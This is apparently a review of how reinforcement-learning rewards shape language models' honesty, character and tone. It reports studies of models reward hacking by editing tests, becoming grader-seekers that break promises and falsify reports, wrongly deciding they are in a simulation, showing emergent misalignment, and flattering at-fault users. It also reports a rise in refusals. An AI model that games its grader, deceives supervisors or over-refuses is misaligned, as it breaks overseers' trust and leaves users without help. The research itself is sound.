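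One explanation is that the model loses track of an instruction after thousands of tokens of reasoning. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B followed them 59.3% of the time, up from 43.8%, but it solved 63.8% of the problems, down from 70.0%. A reminder can't restore an ability that training has erased, so at least some of the failures to follow instructions come from long reasoning at run time.

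### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Suppose a patient's medicine label is smudged and the model can't be sure of the dose. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, while "I don't know" gets 0. Guessing scores higher whenever p is above 0, so the reward favours it even though users value a model that admits when it is unsure.

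*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested four models before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Every training question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for the other models too. This is much better evidence about the reward than a comparison of released models, because it compares the same models before and after training that rewarded correct answers.

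They then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable by removing or changing key information, and gave a reward of 1 for declining those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and stayed at 72% on a set of harder problems.

The effect carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens live. The model declined 99% of these, up from 9% with ordinary training. But all of the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could tell which factual questions it could answer.

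*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models were already overconfident in mathematics and that training on correctness made them more so. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a benchmark on which reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24%, but across only two pairs of models.

Damani and colleagues at MIT changed the reward to discourage this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their models state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, alongside each answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

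Reward = c − (q − c)²

If the model has a 60% chance of being right and claims certainty, it earns 0.2 on average. If it states 60%, it earns 0.36, the most it can get with that answer. A model that accurately states its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a logarithmic penalty, which also encourages honest confidence, could reward deliberate mistakes. An honest answer at 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The squared penalty never exceeds 1 and doesn't create this incentive.

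A developer can also encourage abstention without asking for a confidence estimate. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the developer requires. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. If a hospital wanted at least 95% confidence before its assistant stated a dose, a wrong answer would score −19.

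The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler version used in a full-scale training run. A correct answer receives a reward of 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 50%. Under GRPO's standard scaling, these rewards give the same advantages as 1, 0 and −1. This training made up about 3% of the reinforcement learning. The developers found that the model committed to wrong answers more often when it reasoned for longer, and that the abstention reward seemed to reduce this tendency. To stop the model from exploiting the rule, they also had to instruct the judge to penalise empty answers and responses that listed several answers.

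## Whether the assistant keeps one character across tasks

A language model has a character even when nobody assigns it a role. People who ask ChatGPT or Claude about a prescription get a polite, well-informed assistant, and they expect the same one when they ask for help with code. Developers train this character deliberately. For example, Anthropic used supervised training to teach Claude a long document about who it should be and why, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*.

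Developers who reward a model for solving tasks rarely score its character. If the model has the same character across tasks, training it on programming could change how it treats a frightened patient. If its character varies by task, the same training could make it less honest about code while it stays pleasant in conversation, and a developer who tested only conversation would miss the change.

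### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, a February post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that an assistant's behaviour comes largely from a single character. Pretraining text is by and about many kinds of people, real and fictional. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job Linda is applying for, a model has to track what each of them knows and wants. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects one of them, "the Assistant", and refines it. Marks and colleagues credit earlier writers with the general idea.

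On this account, reinforcing a response should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, in other ways too. The main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training in bad behaviour has broad effects. For example, models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests went on to express a desire to harm humans. People who slip security holes into other people's programs are more likely to be malicious, so the training is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. The same training does not have this effect when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it then shows only that the Assistant follows instructions.

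This suggests another way that tone could change without being rewarded. If training reinforces a bare answer such as "15 ml", it might favour a brusque character, who would also be brusque about other things. But all kinds of people write terse solutions to mathematics problems, so these may reveal little about character. The emergent misalignment results come from training on harmful responses and don't show that correct but curt ones have a similar effect.

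Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The underlying model might be a neutral engine that simulates the character, or it might have aims of its own and play the character to serve them. The LessWrong post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* accepts that supervised fine-tuning mostly changes which personas a model expresses, but argues that reinforcement learning does more than select among them.

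If the assistant kept one character across tasks, a model that did well on one test of good behaviour should do well on the others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, checked this across the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but so weak that a model's score on one test is little help in predicting its score on another. A single factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance, though some of this shared variation could reflect newer models being better at most things.

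### The argument for split personas

In *RL creates split personas*, Betley (2026) accepts that post-training strengthens the Assistant, but argues that heavy reinforcement learning also makes character depend on context. On this view, the model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn a reward in each context. A persona here includes beliefs as well as values, such as the belief that the current task is a simulation. The August 2026 post presents no new experiments, and Betley is quite confident that the framing makes sense but calls it far from proven.

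Suppose some programming tasks reward a model for cheating, perhaps by altering its code's tests. Each rewarded cheat strengthens both a general habit of cheating and a narrower habit of cheating on similar tasks. Training on ordinary conversations and honest tasks weakens the general habit, but these rarely resemble the tasks that reward cheating, so part of the narrower habit survives. The model still replies considerately to a patient, but it gives a programmer code that passes only because it changed the tests. Betley suggests that no amount of alignment training may make a model reliably well behaved while developers also train it on tasks that reward misbehaviour.

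One of Betley's examples is an incident that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos 5. The model reasoned that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if the internet it was using were real. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that certified its connections. If training rewards hacking and never penalises a model for mistaking the real internet for a simulation, that mistake helps the model earn reward. Anthropic also reported that its most recent model stopped when it realised that its environment was real. Betley speculates that this model had been through less reinforcement learning, and predicts that more training on hackable tasks would teach it the same mistake.

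The model may instead have one persona that works out what the grader (whatever scores the output) rewards in each setting and acts accordingly. Betley takes this explanation from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and is unsure which account is better. Split personas more naturally explain habits with arbitrary triggers. For example, a model could learn to give one-token answers whenever a prompt contains the word "banana", and it is hard to believe that it would imagine a grader that rewards this.

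But split personas don't explain why models mention graders more often as training continues. Betley suggests, with about 30% confidence, that models use "the grader would want this" as an all-purpose excuse for misbehaviour. In a reply to the post, a researcher on the grader study objects that, by the end of training, reasoning about graders seems to earn more reward even when the model isn't misbehaving. Models might therefore learn it because it is useful. Another reply compares the problem to addiction, with one character acting on a compulsion and then rationalising it. A third describes anecdotal experience of models sliding gradually into cheating during a task, but often answering honestly if someone asks whether they are doing what they should.

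The replies also cite an experiment from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on many varied examples of real reward hacks. The model pursued reward even through harmful or deceptive actions, but appeared aligned where nothing suggested grading. This fits Betley's prediction and counts against the simplest version of the persona selection model, under which so much cheating should have made the Assistant worse everywhere. However, a model whose only goal was to please graders could behave the same way. Because Anthropic chose tasks that rewarded cheating, the experiment shows that training can split a model's behavior in this way, but not how often ordinary training does so.

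### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does what its grader rewards. The two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the team changed what the model believed about the grader and measured whether its behaviour changed.

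Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and transcripts. In one version, the documents claim that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learns the reverse. About 4,600 documents cover each side's preference. They describe only what the grader or the users like, never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers avoided putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

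Let p be the rate of list comprehensions when the model believes the grader prefers them, and q the rate when it believes the grader prefers loops. The measure is

gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds rather than percentages keeps the measure informative when a rate is near 0% or 100%.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that taught OpenAI's o3 to solve tasks, without any safety training. They tested three features of programming style, each with no right answer, on 14 sets of tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, that of OpenAI's leadership or fictional European laws. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each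 other, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to all synthetic documents. The grader's advantage clearly increased on some sets of tasks, but results were mixed on others.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The documents claimed either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and the gap calculated from those percentages.

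| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. It broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded completion. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

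These results concern the model's sensitivity to the grader, which may not appear in its written reasoning. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that o3 reasoned explicitly about graders more often as training progressed. But in a separate set of tests in the new study, the early and late checkpoints mentioned graders at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Counting such mentions could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

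Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids many of the problems of comparing released models. But the results come from only one run, and the tasks were mostly short programming problems. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. A reward for honesty might have prevented the change, but there was no matching run to test this.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model, before and after RLVR and found no such increase. This suggests that RLVR doesn't always make models follow their graders. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model might come from a poor setup, and they had to revise their own documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results.

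The opportunity to cheat may matter more than verifiable rewards as such. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used RLVR to train two models on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on short Python problems, measuring how far the rate of list comprehensions shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Neither model's training had mentioned this preference, so learning to cheat seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

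### Sixty runs with a self-chosen reward

The o3 checkpoints moved in a fairly consistent direction, but *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how much a small model can change when it has no outside standard to follow. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, its welfare, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. In half of the runs, Zhong only asked the model for a number. In the other half, Zhong also told it that it could use the chance to shape itself.

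All 60 runs began with the same model and the same prompts in the same order, but they ended with different personas. One trained model expressed love for the universe, one wrote as a Party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. One learned to call its answer a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10". Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 from Alibaba, but some trained versions called themselves Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China.

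The experiment made drift easy because training reinforced whichever answers the model rated highly, and each update to its answers could also change how it rated the next ones. Chance differences early in a run could therefore grow. Zhong rewarded the rating only for being a valid number, so training did not directly reward generous ratings.

Zhong calls this a toy project and did not test the effect of most design choices. Many of the trained models also answered "yes" to almost any question, which inflates the number that claimed to be conscious or to have feelings. The setup also rewarded character, since the model could reward any persona. A mathematics checker applies the same standard throughout training, so it wouldn't create this feedback loop. The control runs of Clark and colleagues are closer to training with such a checker, but they concern grammar rather than character, since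 the random seed decided between two equally correct phrasings.

### Adding a reward for character

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested what happens when developers do reward character. They defined 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote conversations that called for these traits in 12 areas of life, along with criteria for judging each response. One model used these conversations for 5% of its reinforcement learning and OpenAI's standard mix for the other 95%. A baseline with the same starting point and amount of computation used only the standard mix.

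In one example, a user plans to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, while home alone that week, and asks only for calming films. The baseline suggests films and tells the user to check in with someone if they feel rough. The other model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to arrange a safe taper with a doctor or pharmacist, and offers films for someone already on a supervised plan.

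The researchers also trained three variants to find out where the improvement came from.

| Conversations in the 5% | What the reward favoured | Results compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 non-health tests |
| All except health and science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental health tests |
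| All areas | General helpfulness | No significant improvement on 10 tests |

The last row is the most informative about character traits that go unrewarded. Its model saw the same conversations as the model in the first row but was rewarded only for helpfulness and following instructions. On the same ten tests, the reward for beneficial traits produced seven significant improvements. Exposure to situations that call for honesty or caution was apparently not enough without a reward for those traits.

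The health-only result is relevant to Betley's argument. On a test with impossible programming tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, the health-only model scored 0.40 and the baseline scored 0.14. Rewarding good conduct in conversations about health reduced cheating in code, so the two contexts cannot be completely separate. But the model still cheated often, as one would expect if some of the habit were specific to programming.

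Part of the improvement came with more refusals. The model trained on all areas refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. When the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused, it still beat the baseline on 19 of 20 tests. It also matched or beat the baseline on science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points across all 53 tests but 3.6 on those that used real user conversations, and the smaller figure may be closer to what users would notice.

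Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behaviour would persist when a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both improved by about the same amount when told to be a careful adviser, so the training had not simply made the model ignore its prompt.

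In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The model with the extra reward lost 0.08 points on a general test of misalignment, while the comparison model lost 0.36. But this time the comparison model had no reinforcement learning. A long run with OpenAI's standard rewards might have made good behaviour just as durable, as the researchers acknowledge.

The study measures what a character reward adds, so it does not show what an assistant loses when trained without one. OpenAI's standard mix may already reward some aspects of character, and the 15 traits concern honesty and judgement rather than warmth or humour. To find out how correctness training affects an established character, developers would need to train a finished assistant on correctness alone, using several random seeds. They would also need to measure the same traits before and after, in both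 conversation and graded tasks. If a trait changed, Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition could help identify which training pressure caused the change.

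## Turning subjective qualities into checkable rewards

Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded character by having a language model judge each response. Other developers have tried to keep the reliability of fixed rules by finding some part of a subjective quality that a program can check. For example, DeepSeek's language consistency reward counts English words, which takes no judgement. Persona and tone are harder to check this way because many replies can be equally good.

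### Facts about a character

Some questions to a role-playing model have a definite answer. If a user asks which city a character is from and the profile says Fuzhou, the reply should name Fuzhou. *RAIDEN-R1* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward from such questions, which test facts from the character's profile or from earlier in the conversation.

Each training question comes with a keyword that Claude 3.5 extracted from a good answer. The researchers used a single keyword only if it appeared in the answers of four different models. When an answer could take several forms, a language model listed the alternatives and wrote a short Python function to look for them. For the Fuzhou question, the function also accepts other names for the city. The reward is 1 if the reply contains a match and 0 otherwise.

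The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 2,000 questions and had Claude 3.5 mark the trained model's replies on six tests. The table gives the percentage that Claude marked correct.

| Test | Rewarded in training | Before | After GRPO | After SFT on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the character's profile | yes | 86.6 | 88.0 | 77.2 |
| Memory of the conversation | yes | 80.3 | 88.7 | 86.9 |
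| Handling claims that contradict the profile | no | 84.8 | 81.4 | 71.2 |
| Limits of what the character knows | no | 62.8 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| Moving a topic forward | no | 37.3 | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| Changing topic | no | 86.8 | 84.2 | 15.8 |

GRPO improved both rewarded abilities, but the other four declined. The score for recognizing the limits of a character's knowledge fell 11 points, more than either rewarded ability gained, though Wang and colleagues describe performance on the four as comparable. When they applied GRPO to a version that had first been trained on examples of in-character reasoning, memory rose from 53.8% to 76.9% and the limits score again fell, from 48.8% to 36.6%. One likely reason is that every training question had an answer the character knew, so admitting ignorance never earned a reward. Correctness rewards in mathematics similarly made models less likely to answer "I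 don't know."

A keyword check also doesn't cover the rest of the reply, so during training the model could add stray material such as code snippets and still earn its point. The researchers therefore required more than 70% of the characters in a reply to be Chinese and restricted repeated special tokens. Those rules keep out code, but they don't check whether the reply is in the character's voice.

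### Labels for what a reply needs

*Character-R1*, from January 2026, checks the reasoning as well as the reply. Before answering, the model picks from ten labels, such as knowledge, style, emotion and engagement, and adds a few words about each. The reward has three parts:

- The label score, with a weight of 0.4, depends on an exact match with the labels in the training data.
- The description score, with a weight of 0.2, measures how many words the model's notes share with the notes in the data.
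- The reference score, also with a weight of 0.2, measures how much the reply's wording overlaps with a reference reply.

These scores tend to run higher for some characters than for others. The method therefore sorts characters into seven clusters with similar descriptions, and rescales each score within its cluster:

rescaled score = (score − cluster's running average) / cluster's running standard deviation

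The stated aim is to stop easy characters from dominating training. But GRPO already compares each response only with others to the same prompt, which all play the same character, so the running average cancels out. Dividing by the standard deviation still matters because it changes how much each part of the reward counts. If the label score has a standard deviation of 0.4 for a cluster of fantasy villains and the reference score has one of 0.05, their effective weights are 0.4/0.4 = 1 and 0.2/0.05 = 4. A difference in the reference score then counts four times as much as an equal difference in the label score. In a cluster where the reference score's standard deviation was 0.2 instead, the two would count equally.

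Training used only 650 examples from the CharacterBench benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on that benchmark rose from 3.73 to 3.83. The largest gains were in memory (3.94 to 4.44) and factual accuracy (2.36 to 2.69), similar to RAIDEN-R1, where the clearest gains were also factual. Its score for human-likeness slipped from 3.12 to 3.03. A smaller Llama model also improved on average, but its engagement score fell from 3.32 to 2.97.

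The ten labels correspond to CharacterBench's own scoring dimensions, so the model was trained to identify what that benchmark measures. Its score on a separate benchmark, SocialBench, rose from 0.727 to 0.769, which is better evidence that it learned something general. Removing the labels or the reference score lowered the CharacterBench average to about 3.77, and removing the rescaling lowered it to 3.80.

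The label score depends on whether the model's reasoning names the right quality, not on whether its reply has it. In one published example, a user asks Xiaoming, a character who sells sweet potatoes in Ho Chi Minh City, why she can't take time off if she is self-employed. The model's reasoning includes the label "Engagement", with a note about encouraging the user to continue. The model replies that she has to take care of her business and it isn't that flexible, which suits the character but gives the user little to respond to.

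### Rules taken from a reference answer

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to ordinary requests. Its method, RLVRR, starts with up to three reference answers to each request. A language model (GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments) lists the key points an answer should cover, picks keywords for each point from the references, and writes Python functions that check style. During training, simple code does all the scoring.

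For each key point, the content score is

length of the longest keyword sequence that both texts share / number of keywords in whichever text has more

The shared keywords must come in the same order, though other words can separate them. Suppose the reference answer to the patient's question about her medicine uses "5 ml", "three times" and "15 ml", in that order. A response with the same sequence scores 3/3, and one with only "15 ml" scores 1/3. A response that gives the whole sequence twice scores 3/6, so repetition lowers the score.

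When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the response, the model wrote wordy answers to fit more of them in. Its average on five tests of open-ended requests fell from 31.1 to 17.8, below the 18.1 it reached without a content score.

The style functions check length, Markdown formatting and other measurable features. They don't check tone, which Jiang and colleagues say the content score captures implicitly. That seems optimistic, because a curt reply and a considerate one would both contain "three times" and "15 ml". Even if the key points included reassurance, the check would only look for a word such as "understandable".

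RLVRR still improved general quality, raising Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average on the five tests from 29.3 to 36.4, compared with 33.7 for training with a learned reward model. Each training step took less than 1% longer than with random rewards. However, the trained model inherits the biases of whichever model wrote the references, and an original answer that makes good points in different words can score badly.

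In the same experiments, training the pretrained 3B model on 10,000 mathematics problems alone raised its open-ended average from 9.6 to 22.6. Training it on an equal mix of mathematics and open-ended requests raised the average to 30.7 and did equally well on mathematics. Any training that teaches a model to respond properly can help a lot when the model can barely answer requests. Correctness rewards can therefore improve general quality at that stage, but much less than rewarding that quality directly.

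### Choosing the better of two answers

A program can check whether a model picked the better of two poems if someone has already judged them, even though it can't mark a single poem right or wrong. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, converted about 20,000 comparisons from existing preference datasets into two-choice questions. The model reads a request and two responses in random order, reasons about them, and puts A or B in a box. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the response marked as better in the dataset and 0 otherwise.

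The researchers hoped that a model that learned to judge responses would also write better ones. When they trained only on these choices, the model's responses became very short, presumably because a single letter was enough to earn the reward. They fixed this by adding ordinary training with a learned reward model, so the final method still needs the kind of reward it was meant to replace. The added training used only 5% of a set of general prompts and had a weight of 0.1.

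With that addition, a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 40.8 on seven tests, up from 32.7. Training with the reward model alone reached 37.5. The tests use different scales, and nearly half of the 3.29-point difference between the two methods comes from AlpacaEval, where the model scored 39.4 with the addition and 28.8 without it. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, the addition raised the average by only 0.5 points over the reward model alone.

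Zhang and colleagues also trained the 14B reasoning model directly on the same comparisons, making the preferred responses more probable and the rejected ones less so. The resulting model scored only 33.8, so the extra preference data alone can't explain the gain. Reasoning about why one response is better seems to have helped.

Although the check is exact, it relies on subjective comparisons. If the people or models that made them preferred brisk replies, the brisk reply counts as correct. Learning to pick the better reply also may not teach a model to write one, just as many readers can recognise a comforting letter without being able to write one.

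### The mood of a simulated user

A reward can also depend on how a conversation leaves the user feeling. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, use a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to play a user with a persona, a situation, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how such a person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. A conversation lasts up to ten turns, and

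Reward = final emotion score / 100

The team calls this reward verifiable because each change in the score follows from set steps of reasoning about the persona and the conversation. But the score is still a language model's estimate of a feeling, and there is no correct answer to check it against.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on an emotional-support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same simulator produced both the rewards and the test scores, so some of this gain may be specific to how that simulator scores responses. In everyday chat, which the training didn't cover, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. Accuracy on MATH500 fell only slightly, from 77.8% to 76.6%.

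The score of 79.2 came from a model that reasoned before each reply. Without this step, the model scored 61.7 and tended to settle on safe, generic reassurance such as "You're not alone". Wang, Ma and colleagues also tried a more demanding simulated user, who revealed less and accepted fewer of the model's attempts to help. With this user, the model scored 66.4 with reasoning and 19.8 without it, probably because the models had too few successes to learn from.

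Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, took up this problem in August. They vary how readily the simulated user confides, how strongly the user expresses distress, and how much the user trusts the model, which gives 24 combinations. As training proceeds, they favour the combinations in which the model succeeds about half the time. If p is the estimated success rate, a combination's priority is

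1 − 2 × |p − ½|

plus a bonus for combinations that training has rarely tried. The priority is highest at p = ½ and falls to zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

In three runs with Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 79.2 on the emotional support benchmark, compared with 72.0 for the plain emotion reward, and its worst run scored higher than the plain reward's best. Human raters who didn't know which system they were reading also rated it higher, at 3.5 versus 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding all 24 combinations without choosing among them did worse than adding none.

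Wei and colleagues describe one conversation in which the plain emotion reward led to a bad outcome. The user is a 23-year-old illustrator whose partner has belittled her work, and her emotion score starts at 40. The model trained with the plain reward sides with her angry account and adds its own insults about the partner. She grows more hostile and ends the conversation with a score of 10. The model trained with the new method talks about the effort she put into her art and her need for recognition, and her score reaches 98.

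The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so we can't tell from it how often such echoing happens. The conversation would have earned a reward of only 0.1, so it isn't a case of reward hacking either. The model may have learned to agree because that worked with many simulated users, then done the same with one who needed something else.

Agreement is harder to correct when it does please the user. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) tested this by rewarding user satisfaction in a mixed population, in which the model couldn't see what type of user it was talking to. Training made the model readier to endorse users whether or not they were at fault, although it could still tell the two groups apart as well as before. To see how both can be true, take a standard measure of discrimination:

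z(share of blameless users endorsed) − z(share of at-fault users endorsed)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a model endorses 80% of blameless users and 30% of those at fault. If training raises these figures to 95% and 60%, the measure stays at about 1.4, but the model now takes the side of most people who are in the wrong. A developer who tested only whether the model could distinguish the two groups would find nothing amiss.

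### Replacing a reader with a pattern

A simulated user is slower and less predictable than a fixed rule, which is a reason to look for a rule that does the same job. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of check on whether a model's reasoning agrees with its answer, a much simpler quality than empathy.

The work began with multiple-choice questions from Chinese legal examinations. Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer, for example by ruling out option B and then choosing it, grew from 7% to 31%. This increase is direct evidence that a quality can decline during training when it isn't rewarded.

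To keep the reasoning consistent with the final answer, Lin and colleagues gave the reasoning to a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and asked which options it seemed to treat as correct. If those options didn't match the final answer, the response lost a point. The second model only has to follow the text, so it doesn't need legal knowledge. Across law and medicine, the share of consistent responses rose from 75.3% with the ordinary reward to 91.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 61%. In a small human evaluation, average readability scores rose only from 3.1 to 3.2 out of 5.

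The researchers then replaced the second model with regular expressions, patterns that a program searches for in text. Answer accuracy fell by 11.4%, and performance on other kinds of task hardly improved. The model had learned to write short responses in a fixed form that matched the patterns, at the expense of working through the question.

A weak reader model can cause similar trouble. The 7B model caught 94% of the inconsistencies that DeepSeek-V3 found, while a 1.5B model caught 40%. Training with the 1.5B model produced simpler, more superficial reasoning that the small model could easily parse. Even with the 7B model, responses became shallow unless the policy had first been taught to discuss the options one by one. This brief first stage also used regular expressions, on only 500 questions, and the requirement was dropped afterwards. Regular expressions therefore helped to establish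 a layout, though using them permanently in place of a reader model did harm.

### A check for a patient teacher

Consistency at least has a clear definition. For a quality such as "sounds like a patient teacher", a developer first has to decide which words and marks to look for. One version might reward an encouraging phrase and a closing question, and forbid a few dismissive words:

```python
def patient_teacher(reply):
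    text = reply.lower().strip()
    kind = any(p in text for p in
               ["good question", "take your time", "no rush"])
    curt = any(p in text for p in
               ["obviously", "simply", "as i said"])
    return int(kind and not curt and text.endswith("?"))
```

Suppose a child asks why ½ + ⅓ isn't ⅖. The reply "Take your time. It's ⅚, which most children your age already know. Shall we move on?" belittles the child and explains nothing, but it gets a reward of 1. Another reply says that adding the tops and the bottoms is a very common first idea, asks how many sixths make a half and how many make a third, and ends with "Have a go and show me what you get." It gets 0 because it has none of the listed phrases and ends with a full stop. In a GRPO group of just these two replies, the belittling one would have an advantage of +1 and the patient one −1.

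The developer could forbid any reply that contains the answer, but then the teacher could never confirm it when the child finds it. A longer list of phrases would catch this insult but still miss others. Each rule also gives the model another pattern to fit, and a model that samples thousands of replies will find phrasings the developer didn't think of.

Rewarding a tutor for its effect on the student avoids word lists, but a tutor rewarded only for the student's success at a problem could give away the solution. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), which trains tutoring models on conversations with a simulated student, therefore balances the student's accuracy against a reward for good teaching, which includes holding back information at the right moments. Even a student who solves the problem unaided may not have learned enough to solve a different one later, which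 is the real test. The tutors have not been tried with real students, and the training used only one simulated student, so a tutor that is patient with that student might not suit a child who is confused in some other way.

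## Reward models and AI judges for tone and empathy

Most people can tell a patient reply from an impatient one, even if they couldn't write a rule for it. Reward models can learn this distinction from people's comparisons of replies, and an LLM judge can make it from a prompt. Both can reward empathy without a list of approved phrases, but they also reward anything else that raises the score.

### Learning a score from comparisons

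A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next word. Developers commonly train it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the reward model scores the considerate reply to the patient 2.0 and the curt reply 0.5. The formula then predicts that people will choose the considerate reply 82% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose the considerate reply, this loss is 0.20, and the update widens the gap between the scores a little. If the annotator chose the curt reply, the loss is 1.70, and the update narrows the gap with a gradient about 4.5 times as large.

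A reward model's scores combine everyone's preferences. Suppose 90% of frightened patients prefer the considerate reply and 90% of hurried nurses prefer the curt one. If the data contain equal numbers of each and nothing in the prompts tells them apart, the best prediction is that each reply will be preferred half the time, so the two get the same score. The scores also don't record why people preferred a reply. If the considerate replies in the data tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to give longer replies higher scores.

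An LLM judge needs only a prompt that describes what to look for, not comparisons, but its verdicts can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Developers train a generative reward model, such as the one in DeepSeek-V4, specifically to judge.

### Reasoning trained on preferences

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, kept the long reasoning of RLVR but replaced the answer checker with a reward model trained on human preferences. They call this reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). The language model reasons before it replies, and the reward model scores only the reply. They trained on about 7,500 real user requests.

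For every model they trained to reason before replying, they trained another in the same way to reply directly. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chat column averages three tests of general conversation, and the scores in both columns come from LLM judges. The SFT stage used replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

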